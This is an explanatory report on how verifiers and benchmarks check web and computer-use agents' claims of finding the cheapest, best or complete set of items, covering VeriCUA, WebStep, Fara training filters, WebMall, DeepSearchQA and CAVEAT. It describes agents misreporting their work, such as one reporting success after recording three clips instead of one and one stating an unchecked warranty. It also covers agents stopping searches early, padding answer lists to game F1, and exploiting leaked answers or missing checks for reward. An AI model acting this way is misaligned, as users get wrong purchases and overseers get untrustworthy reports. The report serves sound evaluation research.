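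In one test, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. VeriCUA found the extra clips by reading the phone's media store, while two other verifiers passed the run. The claim "there is only one new video" covers every file on the phone, but it is easy to check because the phone has a complete list. A "cheapest" claim about laptops or flights is harder to check because the web has no such list.

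When only a recording of the attempt remains, VeriCUA searches it for evidence in the agent's favour, then for evidence against it. In one phone recording, an agent chose a park and gave an answer that read well, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. Two of the three judges compared with VeriCUA had passed the agent. They may have missed the map because they each read between three and eight screenshots.

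The closer park was enough to refute the answer. If the map had shown no closer park, VeriCUA could have confirmed only that none appeared on the parts of the map the agent had opened.

The next table gives the results with the machine still available. "Decided" is the share of attempts on which VeriCUA didn't abstain. In the other columns, an abstention counts as a verdict of failure.

| Environment | VeriCUA accuracy (%) | Best rival's accuracy (%) | VeriCUA false positives (%) | Rivals' false positives (%) | Decided (%) |
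|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 90.5 | 82.4 | 7.7 | 15.4 and 16.9 | 82 |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 79.5 | 75.9 | 13.9 | 25.9 and 27.9 | 78 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 86.4 | 76.9 | 5.4 | 21.7 and 24.8 | 70 |

The OSWorld figures may understate VeriCUA's accuracy, because about 18 of its 28 false positives were attempts that the benchmark's official checker had wrongly marked as failures.

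VeriCUA's lead is much smaller on websites, where Sun and colleagues tested it only on recordings. On WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, VeriCUA was right in 82.7% of cases and the best rival in 81.3%. In 23% of the WebArena recordings, VeriCUA couldn't reach a verdict and used its quick initial judgment instead. On one set of recordings, it also used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the three rival judges combined.

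A developer could give VeriCUA a browser and let it visit other shops, but it would then be repeating the agent's search, perhaps after prices had changed. For the phone tests, the researchers save a snapshot of the device and restore it in about 15 seconds, but nobody can do that for every shop on the web.

### Coverage at the moment of commitment

A verifier can also check how much the agent knew when it made its choice. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, measure this on WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten websites that they built. Each page displays data from an underlying model of the site, so the benchmark can log exactly which facts the agent has seen.

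Every task has one correct target. Most also have decoys that look the same in the search results and differ only on their own pages. For each task the benchmark lists the facts that bear on the choice, such as the warranty on each of several similar dresses. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be that list. Information coverage at step $t$ is the share of it that the agent has established:

$$\text{Cov}_t = \frac{\left|\{c \in \mathcal{C} : c \text{ established by step } t\}\right|}{|\mathcal{C}|}.$$

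The researchers report this measure at the step where the agent commits, for example by placing an order. The measure counts facts, so it is not quite the same as the share of candidates inspected.

Two attempts by UI-TARS show what measuring coverage adds to a check of the final result. In the first, the agent had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened one dress, put it in the cart without scrolling down to the warranty, and stated that the warranty was two years. In the second, it had to find a camping product that weighed 0.3 pounds. The first product it opened was right, but it checked the other two before going back to buy the first, so it had 100% coverage when it committed.

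The agent chose the wrong dress, so a final-state check would have caught that attempt anyway. But if it had happened to choose the right one, both attempts would have passed, and only a measure of coverage would have distinguished them. This matters in training, because a final-state check alone would reward a lucky guess as much as a careful comparison.

An agent can sometimes achieve high coverage without opening many pages. One task is to book the cheapest cabin in Chicago with a pool for three guests. The benchmark's model solution sets two filters, sorts by price, and opens only the first listing, which is enough because the site's sort order is correct by construction. In another task, two agents found an email by searching for a code word in its text and never opened the similar emails that the model solution inspects. The researchers say these agents acted on insufficient information,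 which seems harsh, since the search had already ruled out the other emails. The researchers' own coverage formula gives credit for such searches.

Across the six agents in the test, those with higher coverage tended to succeed more often, but not always. Fara-7B had the lowest average coverage, 76.4%, and succeeded in 35.7% of tasks. OpenAI's agent had the highest coverage, 96.8%, but its success rate of 82.7% was slightly below that of Anthropic's agent, which had 96.3% coverage and succeeded in 85.3% of tasks. On the housing site, an agent called GUI-Owl had 96.2% coverage but a success rate of only 20%. An agent can see nearly everything it needs and still choose badly or miss the one fact that determines the answer.

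Adding decoys hurt the weaker agents most. Fara-7B settled on the right target in 64.1% of tasks with one decoy and 32.8% with three, while Anthropic's agent fell only from 98.7% to 89.8%.

Calculating coverage requires a complete list of the relevant facts. WebStep has one because its designers generated every product. Nobody has such a list for a live shopping site, so a verifier there can count the pages an agent opened but can't count the relevant pages it missed.

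### From verdicts to training data

Microsoft uses verdicts like these to choose what its own browsing models learn from. A stronger AI system attempts many tasks, verifiers select the good attempts, and a smaller model learns to reproduce each step of those attempts through supervised fine-tuning. The training data excludes rejected attempts, so the smaller model never learns that they were bad.

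*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which kept 145,603 trajectories. Its verifiers agreed with people 83.3% of the time, passing 16.7% of failed attempts and rejecting 18.4% of successful ones. The share of kept examples that are failures depends on how hard the tasks are. If 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed, verifiers with those error rates keep about 163 successful attempts and 134 failed ones, so 45% of the kept examples are failures. If 800 succeed, the share is only about 5%.

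Comparison shopping is one of the harder kinds of task. Successful price comparisons took 32 actions on average, compared with about seven across the whole training set. Only about 1,200 of the trajectories came from the price-comparison task group.

The successor, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), uses the Universal Verifier and keeps a trajectory from a live website only if its process score is at least 0.8, its efficiency score is at least 4 out of 5, and the agent asked the user before any irreversible step that the user hadn't authorised.

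The pipeline uses the process score, for which Rosset and colleagues report false positive rates of 0.04 and 0.20, compared with 0.01 and 0.08 for the outcome score. The threshold of 0.8 also lets an agent lose a fifth of the points and still pass. Under the Jakarta rubric, an agent that picks the wrong hotel and loses all three points for it gets 6/9, or 0.67, and the pipeline rejects the attempt. But if the rubric had five equal criteria and "cheapest" was one of them, an agent could pick the wrong hotel, get everything else right and score exactly 0.8.

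The two scores often disagree. On another benchmark, the system that produces Fara-1.5's training data had 79.6% process success and 57.4% outcome success, so at least 28% of the attempts with good process scores didn't achieve the user's goal. The process score is designed not to penalize an agent when a website blocks it, so many of these attempts probably failed for that reason rather than because the agent was wrong about the product.

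The efficiency filter may be a bigger problem for optimality tasks. It marks down redundant clicks, unnecessary navigation and repeated checks, which is reasonable for most tasks. But a visit to a second shop looks unnecessary in hindsight if the prices there are higher. UI-TARS's checks of the other two camping products could look unnecessary too. Awadallah and colleagues don't report how often the filter removes careful comparisons.

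### When a suboptimal purchase passes

No published experiment seems to have trained browsing agents on "cheapest" tasks with a verifier that misses better options. We can therefore only reason about what such an agent would learn, and the numbers in the next two examples are invented.

Suppose the system that produces the training data makes 1,000 attempts at finding the lowest price. In 700 of them it opens five pages and names the lowest price it saw, and in the other 300 it opens thirty. All the answers look plausible, and the verifier passes every one. Because this filtering leaves the mix of attempts unchanged, a model trained on them will stop after the fifth page about 70% of the time, as the original system did. If an efficiency judge then rejects half of the thirty-page attempts, the share of five-page attempts rises to 82%.

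Reinforcement learning can have a stronger effect in the same direction. Suppose each page has a 2% chance of ending the attempt because the site blocks the agent or something breaks. A five-page search then finishes 90% of the time, and a thirty-page search finishes 55% of the time. Suppose also that the thirty-page search always finds the cheapest laptop if it finishes, while the five-page search finds it half the time.

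| | Five pages | Thirty pages |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt finishes | 90% | 55% |
| User gets the cheapest laptop | 45% | 55% |
| Average reward if every finished attempt passes | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The thorough search serves the user better, but training rewards the quick one more. The thorough search would earn more only if the verifier caught about 80% of the quick search's wrong answers. A reward based on the Universal Verifier's process score would reduce the quick search's advantage, because it deducts no points for a blocked site. The two searches would then earn about the same. Penalties for omissions could make the thorough search earn more, at least where the verifier can identify the places the agent skipped.

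Research on other kinds of task supports part of this argument. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect verifiers in reinforcement learning, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that an agent can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse. When a judge passes an incomplete search, the error looks like one that an agent can learn to trigger, because the agent can stop early at any time.

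The review also warns against relying on tests with a fixed set of attempts. In one study it cites, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% once the model got stronger. The Universal Verifier's error rates were measured on attempts by Fara-7B, a weak agent by current standards, so they may be higher for a stronger agent.

In the closest experiment, on agents that work by typing commands, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained on 3,500 randomly chosen tasks from an unfiltered collection did clearly worse on average than the paper's main model. Some of those tasks gave full reward to agents that had found a leaked answer or exploited a missing check. Others gave no reward for correct work, so the experiment can't show how much of the worse performance came from false positives.

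Developers can avoid the problem by building the website themselves. Part of Fara-1.5's training data comes from six imitation websites, including a marketplace, whose databases the developers control. For questions about what is on a site, they calculate the answer in advance or write a database query that produces it. A query for the cheapest listing checks every row, so an agent that stops early and misses that listing fails. Awadallah and colleagues prefer an imitation site whenever a task allows one, but these sites supply only 12.8% of the training mix, while web trajectories make up 60%.

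## How WebMall and DeepSearchQA fix the right answer in advance

The WebMall benchmark tests comparison shopping across four simulated electronics shops, and because its designers run the shops, they can look up the lowest price. DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark, asks for lists of facts from the open web, but only about data that shouldn't change. In both, the designers search the whole range once and store the result in an answer key, so checking an agent's reply means comparing it with the key. This applies Wei's point about preparation to claims that would otherwise take a lot of work to check.

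Fixing the right answer in advance can save a lot of time. WebMall's shops hold 4,421 offers, and a person would need about twelve hours to read them all at ten seconds each. If developers then ran 1,000 attempts at one question, that would be about 44 seconds of reading per attempt. The person's notes would also help with the next question about the same shops.

An answer key also removes the advantage of stopping early. In the invented example of a five-page and a thirty-page search for the cheapest laptop, a verifier with the right answer would reward only the attempts that found that laptop, so the thirty-page search would earn more reward.

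### Four shops and 91 tasks

*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) fills its shops with real product offers from the October 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each shop has between 1,020 and 1,156 offers and its own design, search bar and category tree. The offers come from hundreds of retailers, so two shops may describe the same graphics card in quite different words.

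Each of WebMall's 91 tasks consists of an instruction and the web addresses of the correct offers. In 26 tasks the agent must find the cheapest offer for a product, such as a new white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage. In another 23 it must find every offer that fits a precise description, such as the AMD Ryzen 9 5900X processor. The rest involve vaguer searches, filling a shopping cart and checking out.

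The team chose offers by hand while writing the tasks and then distributed them across the shops, so they knew where many of the right answers were. Some offers carried a standard product number, which let the team group offers for the same product from different retailers.

That doesn't guarantee that nothing else in the shops fits. An offer chosen for one task may also answer another, especially when the request is as loose as "compact keyboards" suited to working remotely with a laptop. Domain experts cross-checked the tasks and solutions, and the team revised them after several agent runs and human trials. Such trials can make a gap in the key easy to find, since someone only has to look at the page that an agent or a person returned. But a suitable offer that no agent or person found would still be missing from the key.

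WebMall counts a task as complete only if the agent returns every correct offer and nothing else. It also gives partial credit through F1, which combines precision (the share of returned items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the agent returned). If $S$ is the set of items in an answer and $G$ is the set in the key, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|}.$$

An agent that returns three of four correct offers and nothing else has an F1 of 6/7, or 0.86, but hasn't completed the task.

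### GPT-5.4 on cheapest and specific products

Peeters and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in several settings. In the two settings with the best results, the agent read each page as a structured text outline. In one of them, it also had a notepad that it could keep from page to page.

| Setting | Cheapest: completed | Cheapest: F1 | Specific: completed | Specific: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page outline | 54% | 65% | 69% | 85% |
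| Page outline and notepad | 63% | 68% | 65% | 77% |

GPT-5.4's best results were therefore 63% completion and an F1 of 68% on cheapest-product tasks, and 69% and 85% on specific-product tasks. These differences don't show that optimality claims are harder, because the specific-product tasks ask for all offers. Each answer is then a completeness claim, which takes just as wide a search to support. The best figures also come from different settings. With the notepad, the agent completed almost the same share of both kinds of task.

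The difference in F1 may come more from the scoring than from the agent. Most requests for the cheapest offer presumably have one right answer, so a single wrong offer scores 0, whereas a request for all offers allows partial credit. A designer could isolate the difficulty of finding the cheapest offer by asking about the same products twice, once for the cheapest offer and once for all offers.

The scoring also treats near misses more harshly than most shoppers would. If the lowest price is $690, an agent that finds an offer for $695 gets the same score as one that finds an offer for $900. A developer using such an answer key for training could give more reward for prices closer to the lowest.

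### Other ways into the same shops

Clicking through shop pages is slow, and an agent can reach the same offers in other ways. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared four of them on WebMall's tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on the cheapest-product tasks. Tokens and time are averages per task.

| Interface | How the agent finds offers | Completed | F1 | Tokens | Time |
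|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | Clicks and types on the shops' web pages | 75% | 0.75 | 194,594 | 465 s |
| RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) | Queries one search engine that has indexed all four shops | 72% | 0.78 | 70,736 | 129 s |
| MCP (Model Context Protocol) | Calls a search function that each shop defines in its own way | 69% | 0.72 | 94,017 | 76 s |
| NLWeb | Sends each shop a plain-language question and gets records in a standard format | 65% | 0.75 | 58,185 | 60 s |

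The three alternatives to web pages were much faster and used far fewer tokens, but they didn't clearly find more of the cheapest offers. The group has 26 tasks, and the four completion rates differ by at most about three tasks. GPT-5 also completed more of these tasks through web pages than the newer GPT-5.4 did in the WebMall results, so differences of this size may not mean much.

Across all task types and four models, the alternatives had average F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.77, compared with 0.67 for web pages. Their advantage was less clear on the cheapest-product tasks alone, where they averaged 0.60 to 0.68 and web pages averaged 0.61.

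One likely reason is that the three alternatives return the offers closest in meaning to a query, not every offer in a shop. An agent still has to think of enough queries, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 typically tried only one or two per task when using RAG.

An agent can find the correct offer and still leave it out of its answer. In its RAG runs on cheapest-product tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 omitted 12 correct offers, although 11 of them had appeared in its search results. Agents using MCP and NLWeb often picked offers that were only slightly too expensive. Steiner and colleagues suggest simple checks on prices and product attributes before an agent answers.

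Fast access to prices helps a verifier even if it doesn't make agents more accurate, because it makes repeating the search practical. Opening 1,000 live pages by hand takes hours, whereas a program that fetches one price every half second needs a little over eight minutes, and a function that returns 100 prices at a time needs ten calls. The adversary argument still applies, so the program has to read all 1,000 prices, but each reading takes very little time. The program can also run as soon as the agent answers, which leaves less time for prices to change. This only works if the function lists every offer, not only the best matches for a query.

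### Programs that try every option

In *Position*, Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue that websites should offer agents "web verbs", functions with named inputs and structured results. Their example `get_direction` takes two places and returns the distance, travel time and route. The function may work by filling in the boxes on Google Maps, but the agent only has to call it. An agent can then write a short program that calls such functions in a loop.

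One test request was to recommend museums and hotels in Anchorage for a three-day trip, with two museums a day, and to rank the hotels by total distance to all the museums. The program added up each hotel's distances to the museums and sorted the totals. A browsing agent given the same request instead planned one route through all the museums and used its length as the total. The result looked plausible but wasn't based on the distances requested.

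In another test, the user wanted three candidate products in each of seven furniture categories, then the combination with the highest overall rating for at most $1,000. The program checked all $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. The browsing agent chose products one by one until it went over budget, then stopped with some categories empty.

A program like this makes a "best" claim easy to check, because anyone with the 21 prices and ratings can rerun the loop in a moment. But the check covers only those 21 products. That limit follows from the user's request for three candidates per category, but a better set may exist among the products left out. Trying every combination also soon becomes impractical. With 100 candidates per category, there would be 100 trillion, and the program would need a more efficient method.

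Jiang and colleagues built verbs for more than ten websites and completed over 100 complex tasks with them. They chose their two comparisons with a browsing agent to illustrate an argument, so the comparisons don't show how often browsing agents make such mistakes. Adoption is probably the bigger obstacle. Some sites depend on human visitors for advertising, and Jiang and colleagues accept that these sites may have little reason to help automated ones. They suggest that outside developers could write the first verbs, much as they write browser extensions. For a "cheapest" claim, someone would have to write verbs for every shop in the range.

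### Complete lists in DeepSearchQA

A designer who can't control the websites can still choose questions whose answers should stay the same. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions in 17 fields, many of which require a complete list. One example is to list all countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75, and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Naming the source and the year fixes both the data to search and the answer.

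Some single-answer questions require an optimality claim. One asks which non-Mediterranean EU country transported the least freight in 2022, counting only countries that used all five of air, sea, inland waterways, rail and road. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent found the eligible countries but not all the figures, so it estimated the missing ones and ranked the countries wrongly. The mistake was easy to mark because the answer key already contained the 2022 figures.

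Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the stored answer. The team compared their findings with the stored answer and investigated every disagreement. A disagreement could mean that the stored answer was wrong, a reviewer was wrong, or the question was ambiguous. The team removed the ambiguous questions.

A language model compares an agent's answer with the key and puts it into one of four classes. For example, the key lists Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale for a question about which universities were in all three specified rankings for 2021.

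| Class | Condition | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | $S = G$ | All five universities |
| Correct with extraneous answers | $S$ contains all of $G$ and more | All five, plus MIT |
| Partially correct | $S$ contains some of $G$ but not all | Harvard and Yale |
| Fully incorrect | $S$ contains none of $G$ | MIT |

On DeepSearchQA, Gemini Deep Research was fully correct on 66.1% of questions and GPT-5 Pro on 65.2%. Gemini gave extraneous answers on 10.3% and was fully incorrect on 10.0%, which leaves about 14% partially correct. Its F1 was 81.9%, almost 16 points above its share of fully correct answers. An agent can get most items right in most lists and still give many users a list with missing or extraneous items.

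### Stopping early and padding the list

The answer "Harvard and Yale" comes from a real run. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA*, a page of test results from a company that sells access to AI models, reports that the agent never searched separately for the ranking of US universities. The agent missed three of the five names and reported 55% confidence in its answer. With two correct names, three missing and none wrong, the answer's F1 would be 0.57, but OpenRouter gives no credit for an incomplete list.

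GPT-5 Pro stopped early for a different reason. The question was which major US airports had improved their punctuality ranking. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that supposedly contained the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and ended its search. Gemini came across the same file but continued with other sources and found part of the list.

Searching longer helps a lot. In OpenRouter's tests with one search provider, Claude Opus 5 gave complete answers to 34.8% of questions with one search turn, 58.0% with up to five and 77.0% with up to 25. The average cost per question rose from $0.12 to $3.32. The number of questions varied between runs, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain increases this large.

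The opposite failure is padding, or hedging, where an agent adds doubtful items in case they belong. Gupta and colleagues use F1 as their main score partly to discourage this, and it does punish wild guesses. It still rewards some padding. Suppose the key has ten items, and an agent has found eight of them and nothing else, for an F1 of 16/18, or 0.89. Adding another item that has probability $p$ of being correct changes the expected score to

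$$\frac{2(8+p)}{8+10+1},$$

which is higher than before whenever $p$ is above 8/18, or about 44%. In general, adding an item pays if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 0.6 would gain from items that are only 31% likely to belong, so training on F1 could teach it to include many that are probably wrong. If only a perfect list earns a reward, adding an item pays only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

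Newer models score much higher than those in the paper. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard lists an F1 of 95.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and LLM Stats lists 0.931 for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenRouter's best result, the 77.0% for Claude Opus 5 in August, looks lower mainly because OpenRouter counts only perfect lists. It also let the models read only excerpts from search results, whereas many agents can open whole pages.

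### How lawyers misjudged a search

Gupta and colleagues want agents to distinguish absence of evidence ("I have not found it yet") from evidence of absence ("it does not exist"). For the question about measles, an agent can read the World Bank's figures for every country. If only four countries meet the conditions, the other rows are evidence that there isn't a fifth. An agent that runs several web searches for small countries with good vaccination rates, and finds four, has no such evidence, because a fifth may be on a page its searches didn't return.

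People find it hard to tell these situations apart too. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested lawyers preparing the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The keyword-searchable collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. Paralegals ran the searches, and the lawyers asked for more until they stated in writing that they were satisfied.

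To find out what the searches had missed, the researchers drew random samples from parts of the collection likely to contain more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents without being told which ones came from the samples. Across 40 requests, the lawyers' searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers didn't sample the rest of the collection.

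Much of the problem was vocabulary. People writing about an accident called it an "event", a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation", and the minutes of one meeting began with a statement that everyone knew why they were there. In a week of searching, the researchers found four other names for one technical term, and they stopped only because they ran out of time.

The lawyers had little chance of noticing that documents were missing. They saw only the documents they received, and the results looked good because 79% of those were relevant on average. A user reading an agent's list of laptops is in the same position. Every laptop on the list may meet the conditions, but that is evidence of precision and very little evidence of recall.

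Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers were confusing the two. When a lawyer accepted the first batch of documents, its precision averaged 85.4%, somewhat above the overall average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 20% also comes from a 1980s keyword system. A modern search engine could probably match "unfortunate situation" to a search for accidents, since the phrase might refer to one, so an agent today should find more.

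A search that finds nothing, such as a challenger's search for a cheaper page, is still only as informative as it is thorough. The lawyers' searches missed most of the relevant documents, but the lawyers trusted the results as if few were missing.

### One careful person isn't enough

People with modern tools still overestimate how complete their work is. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 200 tasks that involve compiling large tables of facts. One task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with its date, name, country, city and venue. The answer has 533 rows.

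Ten people each worked alone on two of the questions. They could use any tool, including AI assistants, and take as long as they needed to feel confident their answers were complete. Only four of their 20 tables were fully correct. The average F1 was 69.2% for rows and 82.4% for individual entries.

Requiring every entry to be correct is a severe standard for tables of this size. Someone who had a 99.9% chance of getting each of the 2,665 entries in the concert table right would have only about a 7% chance of making no mistakes, if the errors were independent. Tables also fail because of wrong entries as well as missing ones, so the failures don't measure completeness alone. But an F1 of 82.4% for entries suggests that many tables had more than one error.

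This makes one person's answers unreliable as an answer key. Wong and colleagues had several people search repeatedly and compare their results before settling on the correct tables. Measuring completeness properly was expensive in 1985 too. Blair and Maron's study took six months, needed two researchers and six support staff, and cost almost half a million dollars.

### When the key is wrong or out of date

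Several independent researchers can still miss the same item. If a DeepSearchQA question had an obscure correct answer that each person had a 20% chance of finding, the question writer and three reviewers would all miss it about 41% of the time. If each had a 75% chance, all four would miss it only 0.4% of the time. Adding reviewers therefore works well against careless omissions but less well against items that are hard for anyone to find.

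If the answer key omits an obscure item, an agent that finds it gets a worse mark than one that doesn't. DeepSearchQA labels the fuller answer "correct with extraneous answers", the same label it gives to padding, so some of the 10.3% of Gemini's answers with that label may reflect mistakes in the key. In training, an agent would lose reward for searching more thoroughly than the people who wrote the key. Similarly, a key that omits the cheapest laptop rewards agents that miss it too.

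WebMall's designers can at least search their own database when they suspect such a mistake. A computer can easily find the lowest price in a set, so most errors in the answer key probably come from deciding which offers belong in the set. For example, someone has to judge which graphics cards count as "mid-tier".

Answer keys also go out of date. WebMall avoids this by freezing its prices, which is possible only in a simulated shop. DeepSearchQA's questions refer to fixed dates, but their sources are live websites that may disappear or change, and statistical agencies sometimes revise old figures. Gupta and colleagues expect to review the questions from time to time.

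A published answer key can also leak. Anyone can download Google's *deepsearchqa* dataset from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so later models may learn the answers in training, or an agent may find them while searching. OpenRouter warns that memorisation could inflate scores over time.

Even a perfect answer key for a closed set of shops covers only those shops. This limit applies to WebMall and to other simulated marketplaces with a known best offer, such as CAVEAT's catalogues. An agent in WebMall knows that there are four shops, so it can learn to check all four and stop, without ever learning to look for a fifth. On the open web, it would first have to find out which shops sell the product. A designer could test whether an agent looks for other shops by adding one that the instructions don't mention but a search engine can find, and putting the lowest price there.

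## How CAVEAT tests agents in marketplaces that favour other offers

WebMall's designers gain nothing if an agent buys the wrong graphics card, but a commercial marketplace can earn more from some offers than from others, and it decides which ones shoppers see first. Consumers' Checkbook, for instance, sometimes found sponsored products on Amazon listed ahead of identical, cheaper ones. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated marketplaces to measure how often such presentation leads an agent away from the best product. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, released the benchmark in September 2026.

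### One right purchase per catalogue

CAVEAT has nine websites, each modelled on a widely used real one. They cover lodging, general retail, food delivery, groceries, second-hand goods, trainers, freelance services, crafts and sports equipment. The agent receives a request, browses freely and places an order.

Each request has two parts. Hard requirements are thresholds, such as a price under $1,000, which a product's own page can confirm. Comparative preferences ask for the lowest or highest value of something, such as the lightest laptop or the longest battery life, so a purchase that satisfies them rests on an optimality claim. Let $H$ be the set of products that meet every hard requirement, and let $v_k(x)$ measure how well product $x$ does on preference $k$. The right purchase $a$ is the only product for which

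$$a \in H \quad\text{and}\quad v_k(a) > v_k(x)\ \text{ for every preference } k \text{ and every other } x \text{ in } H.$$

A program confirms this against the whole catalogue before any agent receives the task. CAVEAT also adds near misses, such as a lighter laptop that is over budget or an affordable one with a slightly shorter battery life.

Scoring uses only the order record from the checkout. An attempt passes if the order contains the best product in a configuration that meets the request. No language model judges the attempt, so an agent can't pass by claiming that it searched thoroughly.

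The standard version has 52 tasks with about 70 products each. A harder version, CAVEAT-Hard, has five retail tasks with 2,112 products each, spread over 88 pages of results.

### The same shop with and without steering

Every task runs in two versions of its shop. In the matched control, the order of the results is unrelated to which product is best. In the steered version, eight mechanisms favour products that the designers pick at random from those that aren't the best. Every fact on the pages is true, and the products, prices and stock are the same in both versions, so any difference in purchases comes from the presentation or from chance.

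Li and colleagues also switched on each mechanism alone in the general-retail shop. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, at low reasoning effort, bought the best product in 60 attempts.

| Mechanism | What changes in the shop | Best product bought |
|---|---|---|
| None (matched control) | Nothing | 60 |
| Sponsored placement | Favoured products fill labelled slots near the top of the results | 38 |
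| Preferential ranking | The default order and the recommendations put favoured products first | 45 |
| Drip pricing | The results show a base price, and the price of the required configuration appears only on the product page | 50 |
| Defaults and bundling | The shop preselects or highlights add-ons, bundles or upgrades | 54 |
| Promotional framing | Favoured products carry discount badges and reference prices | 56 |
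| Friction and obstruction | Some choices and corrections take extra steps | 57 |
| Trust signals | Favoured products get badges and more prominent ratings | 58 |
| Scarcity and social proof | Favoured products show low-stock or popularity notices | 59 |
| All eight | All of the above | 31 |

Li and colleagues conclude that every mechanism does harm on its own. The evidence is strong for the mechanisms that control what the agent sees first, but for others the drop is only from 60 to 59 or 58, which could easily be chance. Sponsored placement alone causes most of the harm that all eight mechanisms cause together, so the combined result doesn't depend on an unrealistic number of mechanisms acting at once.

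The main test ran five models from different developers on all 52 standard tasks. The models bought the best product in 78.6% of control episodes and 17.3% of steered ones. GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort had the highest rate in steered episodes, but it still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Most of the lost purchases went to the six favoured products, which agents bought in 1.3% of control episodes and 62.8% of steered ones.

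These purchases were mostly not near misses. Besides the pass mark, Li and colleagues calculate a graded score

$$P^{*} = G \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k^2,$$

where $G$ is 1 if the purchase meets every hard requirement and 0 otherwise, $K$ is the number of preferences, and $s_k$ is the share of the possible improvement on preference $k$ that the agent achieved. If the budget is $1,000 and the cheapest suitable laptop costs $600, paying $800 gives $s_k = 0.5$ and a score of 0.25. Attempts that missed the best product in the steered shops averaged about 0.11. With price as the only preference, that would correspond to paying about $867. (Unsuitable purchases and attempts with no order count as 0, which lowers the average.)

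More capable models resist steering better. In the steered retail shop, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. Earlier research found the opposite for dark patterns, which are deceptive page designs such as a preselected shipping upgrade. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), these patterns succeeded against most agents in around 70% of tasks or more, compared with 31% for people. They worked better on larger models, with the success rate rising from 38.5% to 73.7% as one family of models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

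The two results may be compatible, because a model has to be fairly competent before a shop can steer it. In the same steered shop, the smallest GPT-5.6 model bought a favoured product in 13.3% of attempts, the middle one in 75.0% and the largest in 38.3%. The smallest also almost never made a good purchase, and its average graded score was 0.011. But the weak GPT-5-nano bought favoured products 93.3% of the time.

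### Fifty purchases from page one

On the five large catalogues, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90% of control episodes, but in none of its 50 attempts with steering.

In all 50 failures, the agent stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought a product that met the hard requirements but wasn't the best available. That page listed 24 products, about 1% of the catalogue.

A checker that tests only the hard requirements would pass all 50, a false positive rate of 100%, even though it would get every fact right. It would also score the agent at least as highly in the steered shop as in the control, where up to five purchases might have failed a requirement, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that steering did no harm.

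If the same check were used as a training reward, it would give the full reward to an agent that stopped on page one. Even Fara-1.5's training filter could keep such an attempt if the missed preference had a low enough weight.

A judge with access to the trajectory might do better. WebJudge's sort rule could fail an agent that never sorted, and the Universal Verifier might count the unopened pages as an omission. But only CAVEAT's program, which has all 2,112 records, can identify the product the agent should have bought.

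Even in the control episodes, which have no steering, the best product never appears on the first page of the default order. The agent must therefore have turned the page, sorted or filtered in at least 90% of them. The same model at the same effort can evidently search a large catalogue, and something about the steered shop made it stop searching.

Li and colleagues call this failure premature search closure: the agent stops looking after seeing only the products the shop presented first. They ran the single-mechanism tests on the smaller catalogues, so we don't know which mechanism stopped the agent here. Favoured products filled the first page, which may have made it look like a complete shortlist. Friction could also have contributed, since it adds steps to reaching other products.

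Catalogue size matters. The same configuration succeeded in 90% of attempts in the steered retail shop with about 70 products, which would fill only three pages of 24 products each. Extra reasoning seems to help an agent compare the products it has found, but on the large catalogues it didn't make the agent look for more.

### What a sponsored slot changes

To isolate the effect of prominence, Li and colleagues moved one suboptimal product from its usual place into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. When the product was in its usual place, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 episodes and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they opened its page in all 60 episodes and bought it in 48.

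Fifteen extra visits can't account for 48 purchases, so Li and colleagues infer that prominence changes how an agent treats a product after seeing it. But the agent may have bought the product before it reached a better one, without judging it any more favourably. Counting how many rivals the agent had inspected in each case would help separate these explanations.

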